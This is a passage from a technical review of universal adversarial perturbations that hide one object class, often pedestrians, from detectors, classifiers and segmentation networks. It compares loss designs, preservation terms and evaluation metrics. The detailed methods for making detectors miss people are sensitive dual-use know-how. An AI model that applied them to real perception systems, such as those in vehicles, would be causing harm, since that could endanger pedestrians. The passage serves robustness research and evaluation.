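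On COCO, the dense version lowered the mAP of two CenterNet models from 0.29 and 0.37 to 0.002. On PASCAL VOC, AP fell by roughly the same percentage in every class. Small objects were easier to hide than large ones, possibly because a large object has more heatmap pixels to suppress. A one-class version would need to keep only the attacked class's pixel set, but the published tests do not include one.

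Teli and Oh instead compute their loss from the results on the perturbed image, so a person who reappears through a new box enters the sum at the next step. But the attack reacts to each new box only after it appears, whereas a dense initial set covers many of them in advance. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) reports that misleading the classifier alone gave unsatisfactory results on Faster R-CNN, because the attack can't reach the enormous number of candidate proposals at once. Its pattern for hiding people therefore also attacks the region proposal network to reduce the number of valid proposals. A one-class perturbation could combine the two attacks, but it would have to suppress proposals around people without doing the same around cars.

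### Whether removal is easier than relabelling

*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) compares removal and relabelling directly. Its attacks are black-box and image-specific, and most of the tests use images with a single detection. The baselines are two existing attacks, Square Attack, which here changes nearly every pixel slightly, and Sparse-RS, which changes at most 0.5% of the pixels but by larger amounts. The table shows how often each attack removed a detection or changed its label.

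| Detector and images | Attack | Removed | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, one detection | Square Attack | 27.7% | 5.4% |
| YOLO11, one detection | Sparse-RS | 76.9% | 5.6% |
| YOLO11, several detections | Square Attack | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| YOLO11, several detections | Sparse-RS | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| RT-DETR, one detection | Square Attack | 8.1% | 2.5% |

Removal was easier than relabelling in every row, by a very large margin for Sparse-RS on YOLO11. One reason is that removal needs only one score to fall below the threshold, while relabelling also needs another to rise above it. The comparison also depends on how well each attack's loss suits its goal. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the low relabelling rates on RT-DETR, a detection transformer, may come from a loss that doesn't capture the gradient for changing a label.

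Their simpler tests support this caution. Before running the optimised attacks, they blurred, shifted, brightened or added noise to the pixels a detection depended on, treating pixels inside and outside the detected box separately. They made each change in a single step, without a loss to guide it. Across all variants, YOLO11 had more removals (4,198) than label changes (2,134). Label changes were more common on Faster R-CNN, with 114 against 64 removals, and on RT-DETR, with 483 against 97.

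The softmax, which favoured relabelling for proposal B, could explain the Faster R-CNN result but not the RT-DETR one, because RT-DETR scores each class separately, as YOLO11 does. The counts for Faster R-CNN are also small, and one image can appear under several variants. In Chow and colleagues' white-box results on SSD512, mislabelling lowered the mAP much further than vanishing did, which is another exception to the rule that removal is easier. An attacker who wants to hide people therefore can't assume that a loss on the person score will do so on every detector. *Out-of-the-box* also gives no direct evidence on fixed patterns, since its attacks compute new noise for each image.

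### Detectors with queries or text prompts

A detection transformer such as DETR has a fixed number of queries, learned vectors that each produce at most one object. In the original DETR, each query outputs a softmax over the classes plus "no object". The one-class loss would need little change, because an attacker could sum the person probabilities of all queries whose top class is "person". Hidden objects might reappear in a different way, because DETR has neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. If the noise suppresses the query that detected a person, another query might detect the same person instead.

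Nobody appears to have published a universal perturbation that hides a single class from such a detector. Jayasundara and colleagues attack all confident detections, whatever their class. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) presents another untargeted attack, which perturbs the image slightly in one step and then refines the perturbation over many steps using losses from DETR's intermediate layers.

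The nearest one-class result is image-specific. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) hide chosen classes from detectors including DETR and the anchor-free FCOS. Their noise takes effect only after a particular change to the image. In one example, the detector misses the people when someone zooms in, which could protect their privacy. For each image, they optimise the noise by minimising a sum of losses over several versions, such as the original and an enlarged copy, each with its own desired output. The selection by class could carry over to a universal pattern.

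Single-pass detectors without an objectness score, such as CenterNet, are in a similar position. The category-wise attacks are the closest to a one-class method for these detectors, but they cover all classes and compute new noise for each image.

The attacked class is also harder to define for text-prompted detectors, because they have no fixed list of classes and look for whatever the user describes. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) explains how one of them, Grounding DINO, works. A text encoder turns the prompt into numerical features, which the detector combines with image features and uses to select its queries. During training, a loss compares each predicted object with the words of the prompt. An attacker could lower the match between each box and the word "person", but a user might type "pedestrian" or "cyclist" instead. A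 universal perturbation would have to work for all such words to hide people reliably.

No one-class universal perturbation seems to exist for these detectors either. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* plants a hidden trigger by tuning prompts, which requires tampering with the detector beforehand. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests adversarial patches on YOLO-World, another text-prompted detector. The patch succeeded in 18.2% of cases, on a measure designed to exclude the effect of covering part of the object. Two detectors with fixed classes, YOLO11s and YOLO26s, failed in all cases in at least one test.

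The same work also tests vision-language models, which output text that can include an object's coordinates. In two of them, InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B, the first token of the answer determines whether the model reports an object. The patch could suppress this token, and the models failed in 100% and 97.6% of cases, respectively. Another model outputs coordinates whether or not the object is visible, so the attack could move its box but not delete it.

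## Keeping the other classes detectable

The one-class loss that Teli and Oh use does not change if an attack on people also makes the detector miss a parked car. Work on image classifiers has found heavy damage to classes outside the attack, which counts against expecting most cars to still be detected just because no part of the optimisation works against them. Work on detectors has tested that expectation much less directly.

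### Training on the attacked classes alone

*CD-UAP* attacks groups of classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. In one test on a group of five, the classifier correctly labelled 65.20% of the unperturbed test images in those classes and 70.43% in the other 95. A universal perturbation with a budget of 10, computed only from images of the five attacked classes, lowered accuracy on those classes by 63.20 points, to 2%. It also lowered accuracy on the other 95 by 53.67 points, to about 17%, although the attack's loss did not reward misclassifying them.

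Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same problem with a more specific goal. They aimed for a pattern that gives images of one class a chosen false label without changing the labels of other images. For example, a classifier of German traffic signs should classify "turn right ahead" as "turn left ahead" but still recognise a speed limit sign. When they removed the part of the loss that protects the other classes, the pattern gave the false label to 99.6% of images from the attacked class on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, but also to 98.7% of images from the other classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the figures were 98.0% and 74.5%.

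*CD-UAP* gives no theoretical reason for the damage, but the second experiment suggests one. With a fixed pattern, the easiest way to change the label of most images in a class may be to fill the noise with features of another class, strong enough to override the image's own. Such noise would override a picture of a car as easily as a picture of a person. Benz and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the features of universal noise dominated those of the images.

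A pattern built in another way might be more selective. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute one without any images or step-by-step optimisation. They copy the classifier, delete its nonlinear activation functions, and replace max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, with averaging. This leaves a linear function $Ux+b$, where row $u_k$ of the matrix U holds the weight of every pixel for class k. With K classes and a budget of $\epsilon$, the perturbation for class j is

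$$\Delta x_j=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\ne j}u_i-u_j\Big)$$

Every pixel moves by the full budget, in whichever direction lowers the score of class j relative to the average score of the other classes. A gradient computation on the linear copy gives each row of U, so the calculation takes seconds. Averaged over all classes, patterns with a budget of 10 changed the labels of 34% to 51% of the ImageNet images in the attacked class, depending on the classifier. Random noise changed 8% to 10%.

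In the linear copy, this noise changes the lead of class k over class m by $(u_k-u_m)\cdot\Delta x_j$. When the attacked class is compared with the average of the others, every pixel's contribution to this change has the same sign. Between two classes outside the attack, the contributions generally differ in sign and partly cancel. The linear copy therefore predicts that the attack will be somewhat selective even if nothing in it protects the other classes. But the real network is not linear, and Gupta and colleagues did not measure the damage to other classes. That damage would matter in a use they point out, where an attacker could add the pattern for class j to every image, whatever it shows, to stop the network from predicting j.

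### Adding a preservation term

To protect the other classes, *CD-UAP* uses images of both kinds and a separate loss for each:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{t}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{nt}$$

The attack term $\mathcal{L}_t$ falls when the model stops predicting the labels of images from the attacked classes, and the preservation term $\mathcal{L}_{nt}$ rises when it stops predicting the labels of images from the other classes. At every step, the algorithm draws a batch of 128 images, half from the attacked classes and half from the others, computes the gradient of the combined loss, updates the noise, and brings it back within the budget.

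The table shows what the sampling and the weights contribute. The last column is the selectivity gap, which is the accuracy drop on the attacked classes minus the drop on the others.

| Training images | α | β | Drop, attacked classes | Drop, other classes | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked classes only | 1 | 0 | 63.20 | 53.67 | 9.53 |
| Random draw from all classes | 1 | 1 | 8.00 | 1.79 | 6.21 |
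| Random draw from all classes | 19 | 1 | 48.20 | 19.43 | 28.77 |
| Random draw from all classes | 1 | 1/19 | 47.00 | 19.57 | 27.43 |
| Half from the attacked classes | 1 | 1 | 48.80 | 17.31 | 31.49 |

When a batch of 128 images is drawn at random, only about six come from the attacked classes, so the preservation term dominates and the attack hardly works. Multiplying the attack term by 19 corrects for the ratio of 95 classes to five and restores most of the selectivity. Dividing the preservation term by 19 instead gives the same loss up to a constant factor, which should matter little because the optimiser rescales its steps. The 1.3-point difference between the gaps for these two weightings therefore roughly indicates how much the results vary by chance. Batches split evenly between attacked and other classes do a little better than either weighting.

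Protecting the other classes weakens the attack on the targeted ones. Their accuracy fell by 48.80 points instead of 63.20, so the attack now fails on many images where the unprotected version would have succeeded. The other classes still account for most of the drop in the classifier's overall accuracy, because there are so many of them. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a drop of 48.80 points on five classes means 244 fewer correct labels, while a drop of 17.31 points on the other 95 means about 1,640 fewer.

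### Stopping the attack term from taking over

Even with balanced batches, the preservation term fails if the attack term can keep improving without limit. The simplest attack term is the raw output of the correct class. Lowering this output is always worthwhile, even for an image that the network already gets wrong. *CD-UAP* speculates that in a well-trained network, noise lowers the output of the correct class more easily than it raises it, so the attack term would overpower a preservation term of the same form. Its remedy is a bounded logit loss, where "logit" means the raw output for a class:

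$$\mathcal{L}_t=\max\Big(\hat L_c(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq c}\hat L_i(x+\delta),\;0\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise, $\hat L_i$ is the output for class i, and c is the predicted class. If the output is 6 for "person" and 2 for the runner-up, "car", the loss is 4. Once "car" overtakes "person", the loss is zero and the image stops influencing the noise. An unbounded loss would keep adjusting the noise for that image, making it less effective on others.

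Bounding the attack term greatly reduced the damage to the other classes. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, as the preservation term, they lost 17.31 points under the bounded attack term and 47 to 51 points under two unbounded ones (the raw output and negative cross-entropy). Combining a bounded attack term with the unbounded raw output for preservation weakened the attack, so the attacked classes lost only 23.40 points and the others lost 7.16. Cross-entropy works well for preservation, probably because its gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

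Benz and colleagues also use half-and-half batches and bound their attack term. One part of the term lowers the original class's score until another class leads, and the other raises the chosen false class's score until it leads by a fixed margin. When they replaced both parts with unbounded cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the share of images given the false label rose from 82.9% to 85.9% in the attacked class and from 26.3% to 49.3% in the other classes, so nearly all of the added effect was on classes the attack was meant to leave unchanged.

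Their results also show how the weight of the preservation term affects the attack. Each cell in this table gives the percentage of attacked images that received the false label, then the percentage of other images that did, for one pair of classes in each dataset.

| Weight of preservation term | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0 / 68.4 | 98.0 / 60.6 |
| 0.5 | 90.1 / 37.8 | 94.0 / 31.5 |
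| 1 | 84.6 / 28.0 | 94.0 / 21.4 |
| 2 | 70.8 / 15.3 | 90.0 / 9.0 |
| 10 | 29.4 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 |

On ImageNet, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 more than halved the damage to other classes and lowered the attack's success rate by only four points. Benz and colleagues still used a weight of 1 in all their main experiments. In those on ImageNet, an average of 73% to 77% of images from the attacked class and 14% to 18% of images from other classes received the false label. An attacker could probably get better selectivity by tuning the weight for each class. The paper's measure of damage is lenient because it counts an image from another class only if it receives the chosen false label. If that label is "turn left ahead", a speed-limit sign misclassified as a stop sign doesn't count.

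The traffic-sign classifiers were by far the most selective. On average, 78% to 87% of the attacked signs received the false label, compared with less than 2% of the other signs. Benz and colleagues suspect this is because signs of the same type look so alike.

*SingleADV* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) balances the gradients instead of bounding the loss. It too draws half of each batch from the attacked class, then scales the gradient from the other half by the ratio of the two halves' average gradient norms, so that protection and attack have about equal influence on every step. The attack is also meant to leave unchanged the heat maps that some systems produce to show which parts of an image influenced the label.

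Scaling the gradients to have equal pull may waste part of the noise budget on making correct labels more certain. If the classifier still labels the other images correctly and with confidence, their gradients are small, and the scaling magnifies them.

*SingleADV* reached an average success rate of 74% with a budget of 7 across three pairs of classes and four ImageNet classifiers. The average "leakage rate", the share of images from other classes that the classifier got wrong, was 33%, compared with 36% for an earlier universal attack that did not try to preserve the heat maps. The improvement is small, and the rate is hard to interpret because the four classifiers mislabel 22% to 29% of ImageNet images without any noise. If such images were among those tested, ordinary errors would account for most of the 33%. Abdukhamidov and colleagues list interference with other classes as a limitation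 of their attack and write that they did not consider it extensively.

### Hiding pedestrians in a labelled street scene

Semantic segmentation is a closer model for detection than classification is, because a street scene contains both the attacked class and the protected classes, whereas in classification they are in different images. A segmentation network gives every pixel a class label, such as "road", "car" or "person". In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) computed a universal perturbation that hides all pedestrians from such a network and is meant to leave the rest of its output unchanged. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 44 cities, at 1024 by 512 pixels.

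Their attack starts by constructing the output it wants for each training image:

1. Run the network on the clean image and record the label of every pixel.
2. Find the pixels labelled "person".
3. Give each of them the label of the nearest pixel outside this set, so that a man in front of a wall becomes wall.
4. Keep all other labels.

The attack needs no correct labels, only the network's own predictions. A single loss then covers both goals, because it penalises any pixel whose label departs from the desired one. Metzen and colleagues split it into two sums with a weight ω:

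$$J^{\omega}=\frac{1}{|I|}\Big\{\omega\sum_{I_o}J_{cls}+(1-\omega)\sum_{I_{bg}}J_{cls}\Big\}$$

$I$ is the set of all pixels, $I_o$ is the set of pixels originally labeled "person", and $I_{bg}$ is the set of remaining pixels, called background even where they show cars. $J_{cls}$ is the classification loss for one pixel, measured against its desired label. The sum over $I_{bg}$ is the preservation term.

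The same noise affects every pixel's label, so a change that makes the network more certain of one pixel's correct label may prevent another pixel from reaching its desired label. Metzen and colleagues therefore set a pixel's loss to zero when the network already gives it the desired label with a confidence above 0.75. This works roughly like the bounded logit loss, but applies to each pixel instead of each image. Background pixels that the network already labels confidently add nothing to the loss at the start, and they begin to count only when the noise pushes their confidence below the cut-off.

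To make the pattern universal, the method averages the gradient over 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians, changes every pixel by one unit in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result to the budget, repeating these steps 60 times. A pattern as large as the image has over 1.5 million adjustable values, so it can fit the training images too closely. The method therefore optimises a square tile of 512 by 512 pixels and repeats it across the image, which halves the number of values. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in new images but changed more of the background.

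The next table gives the results on the validation images, which the attack had not used, with a budget of 10.

| ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

The weights must be this extreme because pedestrians fill only a small part of the picture. If they cover 1% of it, the unweighted loss includes 99 background pixels for every pedestrian pixel, an imbalance much like that of the random batches in *CD-UAP*. A weight of 0.99 would give the two groups equal total weight, and 0.9999 would give the pedestrians about a hundred times the weight of the background. The confidence cut-off changes these proportions during the attack because it removes most of the undisturbed background from the sum.

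Hiding one class conflicts with keeping the others detectable because the same pattern is used for all images. When Metzen and colleagues computed separate noise for each image, it achieved both goals almost perfectly. A fixed pattern has the same values in the same place whether a pedestrian or a car is there, so it can be selective only if the network responds differently to the same noise on different content.

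The pattern's failure to hide every pedestrian pixel and its damage to the background have different causes. On the training images, it hid 100% of pedestrian pixels but preserved only 87% of the background. The 8% of pedestrian pixels still visible in the validation images are therefore a failure to generalise, which more training images might reduce, whereas the background damage was already present in the training images. Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 raised background preservation from 87% to 89% on the training images and from 86% to 87% on the validation images. Raising the budget from 5 to 10 increased the share of pedestrian pixels hidden in the validation images from 81% to 92% and background preservation from 85% to 86%.

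Even with 86% of the other pixels preserved, many labels change. In the example with 1% pedestrians, the noise would hide about 4,800 pedestrian pixels and change the labels of roughly 73,000 others. Metzen and colleagues concede that the resulting label maps look patchy and would probably make a person suspicious on closer inspection. The percentage for pedestrians is also an average over pixels, so it doesn't distinguish between a few pedestrians who remain fully visible and many who each keep a visible arm or leg. That difference could matter a great deal for an emergency brake.

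### What detectors have been shown to do

Li and colleagues claim that the class-specific version of U-DOS removes detections of the chosen class and leaves the others unchanged. If so, detectors would behave very differently from the classifiers in *CD-UAP*. The original loss, as Teli and Oh describe it, has no term for preserving other detections. Its background term could even make the attack less selective, if the noise raises "background" scores by adding background-like features across the picture, including on the cars.

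The claim needs evidence for each of the remaining classes, such as its AP with and without the noise. It also needs the same figures for an untargeted pattern with the same budget, to show how much damage targeting a single class avoids. Teli and Oh give no such figures, either their own or quoted from other work. They use no preservation term, and they measure only how well each of their five patterns hides the class it attacks. If their "person" pattern also hid every car and traffic light, its result for people would be the same. Their experiments therefore show how strongly people, cars and three other classes resist patterns trained against them, but not whether any of the patterns is class-specific.

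*The Translucent Patch* is an attack on detectors that does include a preservation term. Its printed pattern consists of several ovals, because nobody can align individual pixels on a camera lens. Using a few ovals gives the attacker much less freedom than setting every pixel separately, so the paper is more useful as an example of how to write a preservation term for a detector than as evidence of how selective full-image noise could be.

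For full-image noise, an attacker could adapt Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack by replacing its empty list of true objects with the detector's output on the clean image, minus the people. The loss would then lower objectness around the people and penalise any change to the objectness, position or class of the listed cars. Like the desired output in the segmentation attack, this would protect against false detections as well as lost ones. The thousands of empty candidate boxes would not outweigh the few around people, because a box with an objectness near zero has almost no gradient in this loss. The attack would have difficulty with people standing in front of cars, because neighbouring boxes would need opposite changes.

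### How far the comparison holds

Classification and segmentation give good reason to suspect that a one-class loss without a preservation term also harms the other classes. The networks share features across classes, the noise covers the whole image, and the loss ignores everything outside the attacked class. The same is true of detectors, but there are reasons to expect either less or more damage than in classification and segmentation.

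Hiding one class without disturbing the others should be easier in a detector than in a classifier or a segmentation model, because a detector can report nothing. A CIFAR-100 image that loses its label must get another one, and a hidden pedestrian pixel must be relabeled as wall or road, but a person can disappear from a detector's output without adding a false object of another class. Confident detections can also survive a drop in score, since a car at 0.95 can lose 0.2 and still pass a threshold of 0.7. By contrast, the CIFAR-100 classifier was wrong on about 30% of clean images, so many of its correct labels were probably narrow decisions that a little noise could overturn.

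Objectness makes it harder to keep the other classes detectable, because all classes share this score. The classifiers and the segmentation network have no such score. In YOLOv3, noise that lowers objectness generally, rather than just around people, hides all classes. In Faster R-CNN, noise that scrambles the ranking of proposals can hide cars as well as people.

Selectivity also depends on the number of attacked classes. On CIFAR-100, the selectivity gap in *CD-UAP* shrank from about 32 points with five attacked classes to about 18 with ten. A pattern that targets only people has one class to hide, although COCO's "person" class ranges from close-up faces to distant skiers.

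## Measuring the suppression of one class

Teli and Oh evaluate each of their patterns with two measures that Li and colleagues proposed. Let $n_i$ be the number of boxes in perturbed image i that carry the attacked class as their label and have a confidence above the threshold $\theta$. Over N images, the image-level blind degree is the share of images with at least one such box, and the instance-level blind degree is the average number of such boxes per image:

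$$B_{img}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[n_i>0]\qquad\qquad B_{ins}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}n_i$$

The term "blind degree" is misleading, because a lower value means a blinder detector. At 0, the detector finds no objects of the attacked class. If four images still have 3, 1, 0 and 0 person boxes, the image-level blind degree is 0.5 and the instance-level one is 1.0.

Measures of suppression need to be restricted to the attacked class, because otherwise, in an attack on people, every car that the detector still finds would count as a failure. Teli and Oh's printed formulas use the probability of the highest-scoring class in each box, whichever class that is, which suits an untargeted attack. However, Teli and Oh write that they calculate the measures for each category individually, which implies that they count only that category's boxes.

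### Choosing the test images

If the detector misses a person even without noise, the image lowers the blind degree even though the attack didn't cause the miss. Keeping only images in which the detector finds the attacked class before the attack, as Teli and Oh do, avoids this. They point out that even the best detectors of the time had an AP below 60 on COCO, so ordinary misses were common.

Suppose 100 photographs contain people, the detector finds someone in 80 of them, and it still finds someone in 20 of those 80 after the attack. The image-level blind degree is 0.20 over all 100 photographs and 0.25 over the 80. The lower figure overstates the attack's success because it includes the 20 photographs in which the detector found no one even before the attack. Using only photographs in which the detector originally found the class also gives every class the same image-level starting value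 of 1, provided the threshold is the same before and after the attack.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, express the same concern as an equation. If $O(x)$ is the detector's output on the clean image, $O(x')$ its output on the perturbed one and $O_{true}$ the correct output, then

$$O(x')-O_{true}=[O(x')-O(x)]+[O(x)-O_{true}]$$

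The attack causes the difference in the first bracket, and the second is the detector's own error. Selecting whole images doesn't fully separate the two for a measure based on ground-truth labels, such as AP. An image in which the detector finds one person out of five stays in the set, and the other four count as misses before the attack begins. Matching each clean detection to the boxes on the perturbed image would solve this, but it would treat the detector's false boxes as real objects.

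Selection also favours easy images. If the only object of the class in an image is distant or half-hidden and the detector misses it, the image is left out. This can also distort comparisons between classes. If a detector found people in 95% of the images that contain them but stop signs in only 60%, selection would remove 5% of the images with people but 40% of those with stop signs.

Teli and Oh take their images from the COCO training set, which was also used to train the detector, because they expect more correct detections there. Detectors are usually more confident on images they were trained on, which may make the objects harder to hide than in new photographs. But Teli and Oh report no separate test images for the patterns, so they probably measured the blind degrees on the same images they used to compute the noise. This would make the attack look stronger, because a pattern can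 work less well on new images, as Metzen and colleagues' segmentation attack did. Teli and Oh's results don't show which effect is larger.

### The number of objects in an image

Both blind degrees also depend on how many objects an image contains. Suppose the noise hides each object with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In an image with n objects, the detector then still finds at least one with probability $1-0.9^n$, and finds $0.1n$ on average.

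| Objects per image | Image-level blind degree | Instance-level blind degree | Survivors divided by clean detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The attack is equally strong in every row, but the image-level blind degree is four times as high with five objects as with one, and the instance-level blind degree is five times as high. A class that usually appears in groups will therefore seem more resistant than one that usually appears alone. This affects any comparison of blind degrees between classes, including Teli and Oh's ranking. Dividing the number of surviving detections by the number of clean detections removes the effect.

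Outcomes for objects in the same photograph are probably not independent, since the objects often share lighting and scale. In the extreme case, the noise hides either all five people in an image or none of them. The image-level blind degree is then 0.10 instead of 0.41, while the instance-level degree stays at 0.5 and the ratio at 0.10. Reporting the image-level value next to the ratio would therefore help show whether the failures are concentrated in a few images.

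Other image-level measures can give nearly the opposite result. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test patches that hide pedestrians. They too leave out images in which the detector finds nobody before the attack, but they count an attack as successful if at least one person in the image no longer overlaps any predicted box. They chose this criterion because failing to detect just one pedestrian can cause a collision. If an attack hides each of five people independently with probability 0.3, at least one disappears in 83% of images, but all five disappear in only 0.2%. The attack would look strong by this measure, even though its image-level blind degree would be 0.998, which indicates almost no effect.

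### What average precision adds and misses

Unlike the blind degrees, average precision (AP) for the attacked class does not simply grow with the number of objects, and it penalises false and badly placed boxes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* describes AP and mAP as common measures and notes that their definitions differ in some cases. AP and the blind degrees can give conflicting results, as in this invented example. An image contains three people. The detector finds all three with a confidence of 0.9 and produces no false boxes. The blind degrees use a confidence threshold of 0.7, while AP keeps boxes of any confidence but requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match.

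| Effect of the noise | Image-level | Instance-level | Person AP | Clean detections still matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| All three scores fall to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Two people vanish | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 of 3 |
| Nobody vanishes, but three false "person" boxes appear at 0.95 | 1 | 6 | 0.38 | 3 of 3 |
| Everyone vanishes and three false "person" boxes appear | 1 | 3 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
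| All three boxes change to "bicycle" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| The boxes shrink to an IoU of 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |

In the last column, a clean detection counts as matched if a "person" box scoring above 0.7 still overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5.

Published evaluations use very different confidence thresholds. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) use patches in the corner of an image to hide one class from YOLOv2, and compute AP with a threshold of 0.005. Teli and Oh use a threshold of 0.7, so the two evaluations can give different results for noise that only lowers the scores. Plotting the number of surviving detections against the threshold would show how far the scores fell, which neither a single blind degree nor AP does.

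False detections of the attacked class raise the instance-level blind degree and can also raise the image-level one, so an attack that hides every real person can appear to have failed. Universal noise could realistically cause this, since *Phantom Sponges* (2022) builds universal perturbations designed to add false detections of a chosen class. Its patterns for cars and people seem to consist of thousands of tiny objects of the chosen class. AP has the opposite problem, because confident false boxes lower it even if the detector still finds everyone. To prevent this, Saha and colleagues discard false detections that overlap their patch before they compute AP. That doesn't work for noise that covers the whole image, but matching boxes to clean detections does.

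AP can also fall because boxes have moved or split. Cao and colleagues describe people whose single box splits into several overlapping ones, none of which fits well enough to count as correct. When they tested an existing patch attack trained on YOLOv2 against YOLOv3, the usual success rate, which also requires an IoU of 0.5, was 52%. By their own measure, only 36% of images contained at least one person with no overlapping box. Many of the supposedly hidden people therefore probably still had a box around part of their body, which could be enough to make a car brake. Their criterion may be too strict in crowds, however, because a neighbour's box can overlap a person the detector has missed.

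Relabelled boxes need a separate count, because the detector hasn't lost the object. The detector may also report one object twice, under its correct label and a false one. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found many such duplicates in backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training so that a visible trigger later changes an object's label. With an earlier attack of this kind on the detector FCOS, 99% of the objects with a trigger received the false label, but the detector still found 76% of them under the correct one. On Faster R-CNN, the figures were 99% and 45%. For a class-specific perturbation, the clearest record would show how many clean detections kept their label, how many survived only under another label, and how many disappeared.

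Wu and colleagues note another problem with mAP, which can be near zero both when all objects vanish and when the detector reports only false ones. They propose counting the boxes instead. Of two universal perturbations meant to create false boxes, one produced an average of 346 boxes per image and the other 2.7 on the simulated driving map used for training.

The mAP also can't distinguish successful suppression of one class from slight damage to all the others, because each class has so little weight in it. On COCO, erasing a class with an AP of 50 would lower the mAP by about 0.6 points, while lowering the AP of each of the other 79 classes by one point would lower it by almost 1.

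### A table of attacked and measured classes

To test whether a pattern is class-specific, an experimenter would need to measure every pattern on every class. The results form a table with one row per perturbation and one column per class. Two of the rows should be an untargeted perturbation and random noise, both with the same budget as the one-class patterns. The noise should move every pixel up or down by the full budget. With a budget of 10, noise drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 would change a pixel by only 5 on average, whereas an optimised pattern may use the full 10 almost everywhere.

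The table below uses three of Teli and Oh's five classes and shows which cells their experiments and those of Chow and colleagues fill.

| Perturbation | Measured on people | Measured on cars | Measured on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built against people | Teli and Oh | – | – |
| Built against cars | – | Teli and Oh | – |
| Built against stop signs | – | – | Teli and Oh |
| Untargeted | Chow and colleagues | Chow and colleagues | – |
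| Random noise | – | – | – |

Even the filled cells can't be compared. Teli and Oh report blind degrees for Faster R-CNN on selected COCO images. Chow and colleagues plot each class's AP for YOLOv3-MobileNet on the full PASCAL VOC test set, which has no stop-sign class. Chow and colleagues do at least test on images separate from those used to compute the pattern.

The cells for the other classes are essential, but a large difference within one row isn't enough. Suppose a pattern built against stop signs removes 80% of stop-sign detections and 30% of person detections. The selectivity gap is 50 points, which looks like strong evidence of a class-specific effect. But if an untargeted pattern also removes 80% and 30%, stop signs are simply easier to hide, and restricting the attack to them has achieved nothing. With $D_{p,c}$ for the share of class c's clean detections that pattern p removes,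 a for the attacked class, b for another class and u for the untargeted pattern, the comparison is

$$(D_{a,a}-D_{a,b})-(D_{u,a}-D_{u,b})$$

In this example the result is 50 − 50 = 0. If the untargeted pattern had removed 70% of both classes, the result would be 50 − 0 = 50. The random-noise row shows how much of each drop any noise of the same size would cause.

The closest published example of such a table comes from image classification. *CD-UAP* splits the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and attacks each group in turn. The entries are percentage-point drops in accuracy for one of the paper's classifiers.

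| Perturbation | Drop on classes 0–4 | Drop on classes 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Built against classes 0–4 | 81.46 | 10.24 |
| Built against classes 5–9 | 17.36 | 80.16 |

Differences in difficulty between the groups can't explain this result, because each group loses about 80 points when attacked and less than 18 when protected. The patterns are therefore selective between the groups, although the averages could hide heavy damage to a single protected class. *CD-UAP* obtained the patterns with a preservation term, which Teli and Oh's attack lacks.

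For detectors, Saha and colleagues come closest to the controls that the table needs, although they use patches rather than noise over the whole image. For their universal patches, they split each class's images in half, computed the patch on one half and tested it on the other. The average AP of the attacked classes fell from 76.85 to 56.24. In their image-specific tests, white patches and patches of random noise did not reduce accuracy, so covering a corner of the image was not enough to hide the objects. But for each patch they report the AP of the attacked class, measured on a separate set of images for each class. These figures belong on the table's diagonal, where the attacked and measured classes are the same.

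A complete table would need the same new images for every row. If an experimenter tested the "person" pattern only on pictures with people, its results for cars would come from crowded streets, where cars may be smaller or partly hidden, while the "car" pattern would also be tested on cars on empty roads. Any selection based on clean detections should therefore depend on the class being measured, not the class being attacked. The test should also include cars in pictures without people, because an attacker who adds a fixed pattern to every image adds it to those too.

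## Which classes are harder to suppress

Teli and Oh believe they were the first to rank object classes by how well they resist universal perturbations. Their abstract ranks them, from most to least resilient, as person, car, traffic light, truck and stop sign. Only two of the four rankings in their results have this order, and the number of objects per image could have produced it even if each individual object were equally easy to hide.

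### One experiment, four rankings

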